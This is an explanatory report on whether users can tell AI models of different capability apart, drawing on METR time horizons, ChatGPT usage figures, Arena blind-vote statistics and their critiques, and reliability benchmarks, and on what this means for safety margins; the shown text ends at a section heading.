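# Why users often cannot tell AI models of different capability apart, and what that means for safety margins

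## What the claim says, and which models people use

AI language models are programs that write text and computer code in reply to requests. Most people use them through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Newer models score well above older ones on difficult tests, but someone who wants an email tidied up or a recipe adapted may find the new model's answer much like the old one's. This has led to the claim, still in dispute, that users often cannot tell models of very different capability apart.

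The claim matters for safety because the most capable models can also do the most damage, through misuse or by acting against their users' wishes, and nobody has had long to test their safeguards. If users would hardly miss the extra capability, a developer could release a model weaker than its best, lose few customers, and keep a wider margin between what the model can do and what its safeguards can contain. Releasing the weaker model would have much greater drawbacks if users missed the capability, or were worse off without noticing.

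### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. Anthropic's Mythos was one in July 2026, although only a few organizations could use it.

A hard evaluation is a test whose tasks are difficult enough that even strong models fail many of them. One example is a set of programming jobs that would each take a skilled engineer a day. The capability gap between two models is the difference in what they can do, as measured by hard evaluations. If one model finishes 70% of the programming jobs and another finishes 10%, the gap is large, even if both get perfect scores on an easier test, such as spelling.

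In a blind comparison, a person judges two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The best-known public website for this is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. According to the programmer Simon Willison, visitors submit a request to two anonymous models picked at random and choose the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings called Arena scores.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

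The safety margin is the distance between what a deployed model can do and the highest capability that its safeguards have been shown to handle. Suppose a developer has shown that its monitoring works on models that can do programming jobs of up to eight hours. The margin is wide for a released model that can do jobs of up to two hours, but there is none for a model that can do twenty-hour jobs. The monitoring might still work on the more capable model, but nobody has shown that it does.

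### How large a capability gap can be

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of task they can complete, which expresses the gap between models in a unit people can picture. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each model then attempts each task six times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time.

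To find that point METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Writing t for the time a task takes a human, h for the model's horizon and b for how steeply success drops off, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the probability is one half, whatever the value of b.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps with tools) are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third,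 failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A person who last tried a chatbot in the spring of 2025 therefore remembers a tool that could manage an hour's programming, while the strongest public models now manage more than three working days of it.

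The exact hours are less reliable than the growth. Long tasks are scarce, and for many of them METR has only an estimate of how long a person would need. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. Such an error would probably shift old and new models together, though, so the ratio between them is more reliable than either figure.

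The kind of task is a more serious limit for anyone asking what ordinary users see. METR's horizons come mainly from self-contained technical jobs with clear success criteria, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work. Its November update included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two models can differ by a factor of 27 on programming and by much less on the tasks a given user wants done.

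### Three claims in one

People who say that users cannot tell models apart may mean that most people never use the strongest models, so they have had no chance to notice a difference. They may mean that people who see both models' answers cannot say which model is more capable. Or they may mean that people get no better results from the stronger model, whatever they think of it.

These questions need different evidence. Usage records can show whether people have used the strongest models, but not what they would notice if they did. Blind comparisons can show whether people perceive a difference. To learn whether the stronger model helps, researchers have to give people different models, preferably at random, and measure the work they produce.

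METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a small example of that last kind of evidence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's later Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further). Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single technical task, so it is weak evidence about letters or recipes. But it counts against any general claim that stronger models bring no better results, and it would do so even if participants had been unable to name the model they were using.

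In everyday use, too, answers that users cannot tell apart may differ in quality. Two answers to a tax question may read equally well even though one has the wrong deadline, and a reader who gets that one is worse off. People can also recognize models by their manner when the capability gap is small. The AI researcher Peter Gostev called Fable a "wise owl" and likened OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to a rottweiler. This is an anecdote about two models that were both near the top in July 2026, and it describes a difference in temperament that a user could notice.

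The implications for safety margins depend on which claim is true. If people have not used the strongest models, their indifference may end once they do, and a developer that counted on it will lose customers. If people cannot perceive a difference that still affects their results, holding capability back gives them worse results, but they will not complain. Holding it back has almost no downside only where the stronger model would not have helped.

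### Who uses the strongest models

The claim about use is the easiest to check. Most people seem to spend most of their time with weaker models, though it is too strong to say they "never" use the best.

The share of users who pay is a rough first measure of which models people use. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, from July 2026, reported that ChatGPT had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen. By December, according to the Chinese news site DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg, OpenAI was reporting more than 100 million paying users out of more than 1.2 billion, or about one in twelve.

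The share has grown less than those figures suggest. Kowalski (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* that the new total combines consumer and business plans, whereas the 50 million from February covered only consumers. DoNews also reports more than 9 million paying business users in February. Adding them brings February's total to about 59 million, or 6.6% of weekly users, compared with 8.3% in December. This comparison assumes that OpenAI counted business users the same way both times. Faisal (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that OpenAI has not said how the 100 million divides between individuals and business seats.

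So roughly eleven in twelve weekly users of the largest chatbot pay nothing. OpenAI improved the free service in August 2026 by lifting the cap on text conversations, making a model called GPT-5.6 Luna the default and adding a "Think" button for deeper reasoning, according to *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗*, from the Chinese technology account 数码速览 (2026). The source is weak, but if it is right, free users were on a recent model by late summer, though not on Sol, the one that developers were excited about. Subscriber counts are also an imperfect guide to which models people use, because they measure paid access and don't show which model answered subscribers' questions.

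Even a single app can run models of very different ages. In April 2026 Willison observed that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than its users might expect. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024. Anyone who judged AI by this voice mode was judging technology about two years old, probably without knowing it.

Paying did not always give users access to the strongest models. Axios reported that Sol began as a preview for selected partners before its wider release. Fable went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June 2026 under US export controls, and in July Mythos was still open only to a small number of trusted organizations. The claim that the public never uses the strongest model was therefore close to literally true for Mythos, and it would be even closer to the truth for any model that a developer keeps for internal use.

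Users' requests matter as much as their choice of model. Nearly half of US adults use chatbots, most commonly for basic information search, according to the same Axios article. OpenAI's data use different categories but show a similar pattern. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice made up 28.1% of requests, writing 21% and coding help only 4.6%. These shares understate how much technical work the models do, because they count a one-line question the same as an hour of programming by an agent. They are still a fair guide to what a typical user sees, which rarely includes the kind of task on which METR bases its 27-hour figure.

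People who used only weak models for easy questions in 2025 may not keep doing so. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes individual users turning to ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks over time.

### Karpathy's argument

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, wrote in a widely quoted April 2026 post that he saw a growing gap in how people understand AI, and he gave two reasons for it.

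The first concerns which model people have tried, and when. Many had used the free tier of ChatGPT at some point the year before and based their opinion on it. They laughed at videos of the voice mode failing at simple questions, while the newest paid agents were restructuring whole code bases. The figures on payment and Willison's observation about voice mode both fit this account. However, Karpathy was generalizing from social media posts, not a survey. Karpathy's own use of AI was also unusual. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reported that Karpathy was by then spending 16 hours a day giving instructions to groups of AI agents.

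Karpathy's second reason, which would hold even if everyone paid for the best model, is that recent gains are concentrated in technical fields, while search, writing and advice have improved far less noticeably. This is partly because of reinforcement learning, a training method that has a model make many attempts and strengthens whatever earned a good score. A computer can score code by running tests that pass or fail, but there is no comparable check on whether a letter is well written. The other cause is that businesses pay well for technical work, so developers put most of their effort there.

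Independent evidence supports part of this. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organization Epoch AI, found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have deliberately pushed for improvement. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up in the same way. This does not show that progress on those tasks has stopped, and METR's November update found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too. For everyday writing and advice, the evidence suggests at most that models have improved less and that the improvement is harder to see.

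Anthropic's economic report of March 2026, which Axios cites, found that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. Practice may have taught them to get more out of a model, or people with demanding work may have been more likely to keep using it. Either way, the people best placed to notice a stronger model are those who already bring it difficult problems. Giving everyone else access to that model would remove Karpathy's first reason but not his second, since a person with an ordinary question could compare both models' answers side by side and still see little difference in quality.

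## What blind votes show on ordinary and expert questions

Visitors to Arena make that side-by-side comparison thousands of times a day, and their votes provide a great deal of evidence on whether people see a difference between models.

### How votes become scores

A visitor submits a prompt, and two anonymous models, labelled A and B, answer it side by side. The visitor then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A visitor who continues the conversation gets two new models, which both receive the winning answer as context. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes were the first in their session.

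Since March 2026, Arena has also turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. People in those chats can pick A or B or skip the vote, and skipped votes do not count (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

Arena then fits one score per model to all the votes, using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their games. The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. If one model's score is D points above another's, its expected share of wins, with a tie worth half a win to each side, is

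P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A model is predicted to win 50% of blind votes against a model with an equal score, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 91% with a lead of 400. Only differences between scores matter, since adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged. In 2025 LMArena fixed the scale by holding an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. A coding score of 1,500 is therefore not better than a writing score of 1,450, but the gap between two models can be compared across leaderboards. LMArena can also adjust the scores for the length and formatting of answers, because style affects votes.

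### A pair that only expert prompts separate

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models on general and expert prompts, using data from December 1, 2025. On general prompts, voters could hardly separate Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 1460, from xAI's Grok 4.1, which scored 1465. A five-point difference means that voters should choose Grok about 51% of the time. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440, which means that voters should choose Opus about 65% of the time and still choose Grok about 35%.

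LMArena chose this pair because it illustrates the point well, but it is an extreme case. Opus 4.5 gained 85 points from the switch to expert prompts, more than any other model. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, had a median gain of 15 points, and the rest had a median loss of 9. Opus 4.5 had been out for only about a week, so it had few expert votes. In an expert table LMArena had published a month earlier, recent models had margins of error of around 30 points. If both scores in this comparison were that uncertain, the gap could be from about 63 to 147 points, which corresponds to the higher-scoring model winning 59% to 70% of votes.

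Later rankings also show a wider gap on software prompts than on general ones. In November 2026, Opus 4.5 ranked 54th and Grok 4.1 69th among 427 models on general prompts, compared with 45th and 87th on software prompts.

LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* gives better evidence because it measures the score gap between the best model and the thirtieth. Scores spread out more in small samples, so LMArena drew 20 random samples of general prompts and of "hard" prompts, each with as many votes as the expert set. The average gap was 56 points on general prompts, 66 on hard ones and 84 on expert ones. By the formula, the top model should win 58%, 59% and 62% of votes against the thirtieth. Expert prompts separate the models more clearly, but even on those the thirtieth model is expected to win 38% of the votes.

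The pattern goes back at least to 2024. In *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) had a language model check more than a million prompts against seven criteria, such as specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving. About a fifth met six or more criteria and were classed as hard. Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, was level with the original GPT-4 on English prompts but well behind it on the hard ones. *What's up with Llama 3?*, from LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, reports a similar drop for the larger Llama 3-70B. Its percentage win rate against the leading models fell from the high fifties to the low forties as prompts met more of the criteria.

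### Harder questions or better judges

Arena uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to label a prompt "expert" if its text seems to show the reasoning and framing of a specialist. The label does not depend on the answers or on any proof of the sender's qualifications, although Arena's help page describes the prompts as "created by expert contributors". About 5.5% of prompts qualify. Examples include a question about communication failures in a railway incident and one about how Kakutani's fixed-point theorem helps to prove that Nash equilibria exist. A question about getting rid of algae in an aquarium counts as hard but not expert. LMArena concedes that hired specialists would have sorted the prompts more strictly and with fewer errors.

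This method changes several things at once. Expert prompts are harder, which gives a stronger model more room to do better. The people who write them probably know more about the subject, so they are better at spotting wrong answers. A larger share of expert prompts are also about mathematics and engineering. Arena's data cannot show how much each change contributes to the wider gaps. To find out, researchers would need to have specialists and laypeople judge the same pairs of answers, on both easy and hard questions.

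If voters can tell models apart more easily on expert questions because those questions are harder, anyone who brings a hard problem will benefit from the stronger model and may well notice. But if the reason is that the voters know the subject, laypeople with hard problems could be getting worse answers from the weaker model without being able to tell.

There is some evidence that preferences depend on who is voting. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 100,000 blind comparisons from a rival site run by the data company Scale AI and found that people's professions, not only their topics, strongly shaped which models they preferred. This could reflect different tastes as easily as different skill in judging. There is also some evidence that expert votes track the quality of the work. LMArena compared its expert ranking with GDPval, an OpenAI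 test in which professionals grade work from their own occupations. If one uses the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1, the two rankings put their five shared models in the same order, except that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro trade places.

### What one person can detect, and what a crowd can

Suppose someone wants to find out alone which of two models gives answers they prefer. They compare answers blind, count the wins, and ask whether the count is further from half than luck would explain. Statisticians often accept a 5% risk of finding a preference that does not exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding one that does (the power). If the person picks the better model's answer with probability p, the number of comparisons they need is roughly

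n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × (p − 0.5)²)

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that match those two standards. If the better model wins 55% of the time, n is about 780. If it wins 65% of the time, n is about 90. At five comparisons a day that is five months in one case and less than three weeks in the other. For Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 on general prompts, where the expected split was 50.7% to 49.3%, the answer is about 38,000 comparisons, or two decades at the same pace.

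No Arena voter comes close to that. By LMSYS's 2024 count, about 316,000 people had cast 749,000 votes. The median voter had cast one vote, and the most active voter had cast 591, spread over many pairs of models.

A crowd can still rank the models, because random error in the measured share of wins shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. Thirty-eight thousand people voting once each can reveal a slight shared preference that none of them could confirm alone. The Bradley-Terry fit also compares models that have rarely been paired, using their results against shared opponents. But averaging removes only errors that differ from voter to voter. If most people prefer a confident tone, more votes will only measure that preference more precisely.

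A ranking is therefore weak evidence of what any individual perceives. A 55% win rate could mean that the stronger model has a 55% chance of winning on every prompt. It could also mean that on nine prompts in ten the answers are equally good and voters split evenly, while on the tenth the stronger model always wins. The gap in Arena ratings would be the same in both cases, but in the second, a user who mostly writes prompts of the tenth kind would notice the difference within a day.

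Many voters see no winner at all. In LMSYS's figures on Llama 3-70B against five leading models, about 32% of some 8,300 comparisons had no winner. Voters also reject both answers less often than they used to, though they still did so in about 9% of recent votes between top-25 models, according to Gostev (2026), in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*

### The gaps in late 2026

The general scores that Arena (2026) published on November 22 are close together near the top. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502, so voters should prefer Gemini to Claude 54% of the time. The table compares the leader on each of four leaderboards with cheaper and weaker models. The software scores, which Arena (2026) also published on November 22, cover questions that people ask in chat. The web-app scores, which Arena (2026) published on December 4, come from votes on pages that the models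 built. The expert scores are a year older and date from November 2025, when LMArena launched that category.

| Prompts | Leader | Compared with | Gap in points | Leader's expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 3.8 Flash (mid-tier) | 29 | 54% |
| | | GLM-5.3-Flash (open-weight) | 51 | 57% |
| | | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open-weight) | 91 | 63% |
| | | Granite 4.1 8B (small, open-weight) | 222 | 78% |
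| Software questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | GLM-5.3-Flash | 33 | 55% |
| | | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78 | 61% |
| | | Granite 4.1 8B | 197 | 76% |
| Expert (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 55% |
| | | Qwen3-235B, thinking (open-weight) | 40 | 56% |
| | | DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 73 | 60% |
| Building web apps | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | 107 | 65% |
| | | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (mid-tier) | 170 | 73% |
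| | | Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 474 | 94% |
| | | Granite 4.1 8B | 643 | 98% |

The gaps between models are slightly smaller on software questions in chat than on general prompts, but much larger when people ask for a finished web app. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Granite 4.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, by 222 points on general prompts and 197 on software questions, but by 536 on web apps, where Gemini should win 96% of the time. A plausible reason is that building an app takes many correct steps, and anyone can click a button and see whether it works.

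The votes on writing do not fully fit Karpathy's view that progress there is hard to notice. Fable 5.2 leads on creative writing, where Arena put it 79 points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 44 points on general prompts. Voters evidently see differences between models on creative prompts, though taste may explain part of the gap, since a model can suit readers' preferences in fiction without being more capable.

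The two models from METR's pilot are a more informative comparison. Fable 5 users reached the same level 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 users, which seems to have saved them hours of work. But in Arena's blind votes on chat answers, Fable 5 was only one point ahead, scoring 1,504 to 1,503 on general prompts and 1,538 to 1,537 on software questions.

### Criticisms of Arena

Arena's users are not a representative sample of the public. Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that Scale AI promoted its new competing site as an alternative to platforms that draw mostly technology enthusiasts. Scale has a competitor's reason to say this, but people who visit a website to compare AI models probably are mostly enthusiasts. If enthusiasts are better than average at spotting differences between models, ordinary users would notice even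 fewer than the votes suggest.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the best-known critique, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, says that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 equal versions and a standard error of five points, the top score would be about ten points too high, more than the seven-point gap between first and second place on the general leaderboard in November 2026.

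Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some developers' models far more often than others. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Developers can train on this data, and in the paper's experiments doing so more than doubled a model's win rate on a test built from Arena prompts.

Arena replied that private testing was open to every developer, and that it published scores only for models that developers later released. It has never hidden the practice, and LMArena (2025) advertised more than 300 pre-release tests. A company with the money to build 27 versions still has an advantage, though votes cast after a release gradually correct a lucky score.

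Blind votes do not correct for a developer tuning its model to win them, and Llama 4 showed how much that can matter. The version Meta entered was, in Arena's words, "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it differed from the one Meta released. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightened its rules, according to its statement, reproduced in Willison (2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later acknowledged that the released version lacked this tuning and ranked lower (also quoted by Willison). Scores on general prompts may therefore be close partly because developers train weaker models to please voters. The scores would then be a worse guide to capability, but they would still accurately reflect what voters can see.

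Rankings near the top are also fragile. Huang, Shen and colleagues showed in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) that removing a carefully chosen 0.003% of the votes in an Arena dataset changes which model comes first. Arena (2026) points out that it has always reported confidence intervals and marked the ties they imply. Those intervals cover random variation, not the deliberate removal of votes, but they do give readers reason not to treat first and second place as different. In November 2026, a model with a seven-point lead was expected to win 51% of votes. Gaps of several hundred points, like those between the best and the smallest models on web apps, do not depend on a handful of votes.

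## How ordinary tasks hide differences in capability

Arena voters see little difference between models on general prompts partly because of the ceiling effect, which hides differences in capability when requests are so easy that both models get almost all of them right. If a weaker model gets 98 of 100 requests right, even a perfect model can beat it on only two.

Two models can perform almost equally on an ordinary task and still differ widely on a harder one. *APEX Benchmarks*, a list of scores from Mercor, which builds AI tests and sells training data, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 96.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 96.1% on CharXiv, which asks questions about charts from scientific papers. On ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a whole program from scratch, Opus 5.5 scores 20% and Astra 8%. Someone who used the two models only to read charts would have no reason to suspect that they differ this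 much at programming.

Tasks that once separated models stop doing so as the models improve. Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the open-weight model that trailed Arena's leader by 91 points on general prompts, both score 100% on a 2025 American mathematics competition. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), models now reach the ceiling within months on tests meant to be challenging for years.

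Ordinary work can also stop revealing which model is better. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor gave simplified accounting tasks to 12 junior accountants, who averaged about 37%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, scored near zero on them and GPT-5 scored about 69%, so a user who tried both would soon have known which was better. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 attempts right and other recent frontier models score at or near 100%, so a user can no longer tell the leading models apart on these tasks.

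### How the mix of tasks sets the visible gap

How much of a capability gap a user meets depends on what that user asks for. Suppose kind of task k makes up a share w of someone's requests, and that the stronger model succeeds on it at rate s and the weaker one at rate r. The difference in overall success is then

gap = Σ w_k × (s_k − r_k)

where Σ means adding up over all kinds of task.

In a hypothetical example, 95% of a person's tasks are easy and 5% are hard. The weaker model succeeds on 98% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, and the stronger model on 99% and 60%. Overall, the weaker model succeeds 94.1% of the time and the stronger one 97.05%. The stronger model is three times as likely to succeed on a hard task, but its overall success rate is only 2.95 percentage points higher.

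To find out how long a person would need to detect this, assume that they give each model its own set of n tasks and count the successes. With the same standards as for blind comparisons, and with p and q as the two overall success rates, n is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

That gives about 760 tasks per model. At five tasks a day, the test would take ten months, even though the stronger model fails half as often as the weaker one.

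| The person's tasks | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points | Tasks needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% hard | 94.1% | 97.05% | 2.95 | 760 |
| 5% hard, and the person accepts every hard answer as good | 98.1% | 99.05% | 0.95 | 2,400 |
| 20% hard | 82.4% | 91.2% | 8.8 | 230 |
| All hard | 20% | 60% | 40 | 20 |

The second row describes someone who cannot check hard answers. About two-thirds of the real gap between the models comes from the hard tasks, and this person cannot see that part, so the test now takes more than two and a half years. A person who brings only hard problems and can check the results needs 20 tasks per model and might finish in just over a week. These two people could disagree completely about whether the new model is any better, even if both describe their own experience accurately.

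The formula counts every task equally, but tasks often differ in importance. One failed tax return may matter more to someone than fifty good recipes. The formula also treats the shares of different tasks as fixed, although people stop asking for things a model keeps getting wrong. If someone gave up on hard requests because of an old model, a new one will seem no better until they try them again.

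### What people ask for

Studies of chatbot use show what people ask about much better than how hard the requests are. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) used more than four million Claude requests that Anthropic had matched to a US government catalogue of job tasks. The requests covered about 35,000 tasks, but the 100 most common accounted for just over half of all use. Miller and Tang sorted those 100 into six broad activities: summarizing, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text and finding information.

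A catalogue of job tasks poorly describes much of what people do with chatbots. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a paper from Mercor, cites OpenAI figures in which the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Rijo's breakdown of ChatGPT requests fits this pattern, with coding making up only a small share.

These categories don't show how hard a request is, though. "Technical help" could mean help with a spreadsheet or with a database that loses records once a week. Arena's labels are closer to a measure of difficulty, with about a fifth of prompts rated hard and 5.5% expert, but they are based on the prompt itself rather than on whether models fail on it, and Arena's visitors are not typical users. The formula uses the share of requests on which the weaker model fails and the stronger one succeeds, and none of these studies measured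 that. The 5% in the example is therefore a guess, and the true figure must vary widely from person to person.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls models jagged when they are excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Because users have their own mix of tasks, the strengths and weaknesses they experience may differ from those that developers measure. The paper has no data from users, but it gives a worked example comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro. The score on a mathematics competition rose from 13.2 to 14.25 out of 15, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations of human scores. The score on a set of visual puzzles rose from 41% to 75%, a gain of 1.5 standard deviations. By that measure, a user with only mathematics problems would have seen about a fifth of the improvement that a user with only puzzles saw.

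### Easy tasks that models still get wrong

In the illustrative mix, easy tasks are 19 times as common as hard ones, so a one-point difference in success rate on easy tasks affects the overall rate as much as a 19-point difference on hard tasks. Users could therefore notice a slight difference in reliability on easy tasks sooner than a large difference on hard ones.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, tests this kind of reliability with 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

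The researchers started from embarrassing AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, sorted them into 23 basic skills, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a strong model to fail. They then wrote variants of each question, for example by changing names or the layout of a picture, to form a "family" of questions that test the same skill.

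Four people tried each original question without calculators, web search or AI. The researchers kept a family of questions only if at least three of the four people solved its original question, then removed families with ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. That left 136 families of four questions each, covering 20 skills. People answered 90.8% of the remaining original questions correctly and typically took a minute on each.

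Kelly and colleagues distinguish between a model's ceiling, which is what it can do at least once in several attempts, and its floor, which is what it does correctly every time. (This ceiling is different from the ceiling effect, which is a property of the tasks.) They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the ceiling and hide the floor.

Each model answered every question six times. For the floor, the researchers calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be correct. If c answers out of six are correct, that chance is

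C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. It is 1 for six correct answers, one-third for five, one-fifteenth for four, and zero for fewer. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. The measure is strict, since a single slip in a family's 24 answers cuts its score to a third.

| Model | Right on one try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
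|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, better than the average person, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time. Nearly all the models look identical when they only have to be right once in several tries. GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 differ by less than seven points on a single try, but by 29 points when they have to be right every time.

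Errors tend to recur on the same questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time, rather than 92%. Most of its failures come from a few questions that it almost always gets wrong. A user who never asks one of these questions may think the model flawless, even though it fails nearly every time for someone who asks one daily, including when they ask again.

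An AI model attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, mostly because the tested models had misjudged a position or direction in an image or miscounted objects. A second AI model put the share at 72%. Only 58% of the questions included images, and people found the vision questions the easiest. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its floor only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks, compared with 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks.

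Kelly and colleagues expect inconsistency to confuse and frustrate people who are deciding where to rely on a model. Users may well notice failures on simple tasks more than limits on hard ones. They do simple tasks more often, and anyone can see that a model has miscounted five mugs, whereas few people can tell that a proof has a gap. Differences between models on simple tasks can also be large enough to show up quickly. A person comparing GPT-6 Luna with GPT-6.2 Astra on such tasks would need only about 30 per model to detect the difference. Luna belongs to the same line of small models as the one that reportedly became ChatGPT's free default in August.

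The researchers chose questions that some model had already gotten wrong, and they state that the exam is not a sample of everyday requests. Error rates on ordinary easy tasks are probably much lower, although the comparison is fairer because nearly all the models tested came out after the questions were written. The study also did not test what users notice. In about 40% of the failed cases, the answer was a near miss, such as a count that was off by one, and someone who had asked to avoid counting would probably accept it. Morris and colleagues warn that seeing a model do something brilliant may lead people to overestimate how well it performs at its worst, which would make them check its answers less.

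Reliability on simple tasks is also a poor guide to capability on hard ones. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 20% to 8% at rebuilding programs but scored 20 points lower on the floor measure. Refusals to answer accounted for only about four of those points. Google's mid-tier Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% on the same measure, slightly above the flagship Carbon, though the difference is within the margin of error. So users may well notice that one model is more dependable without learning anything about which is more capable. These results also suggest that a developer could make a model more dependable in everyday use without making it better at the hardest tasks.

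Models are much less reliable on realistic professional work. Mercor (2026) ran models eight times on each of 160 accounting tasks, and even the most consistent model solved only 2.6% of them all eight times. Accountants who use these models for complete jobs will see many failures, unlike those who stick to the simplified tasks on which Opus 5 was perfect.

### Everyday tasks that do separate models

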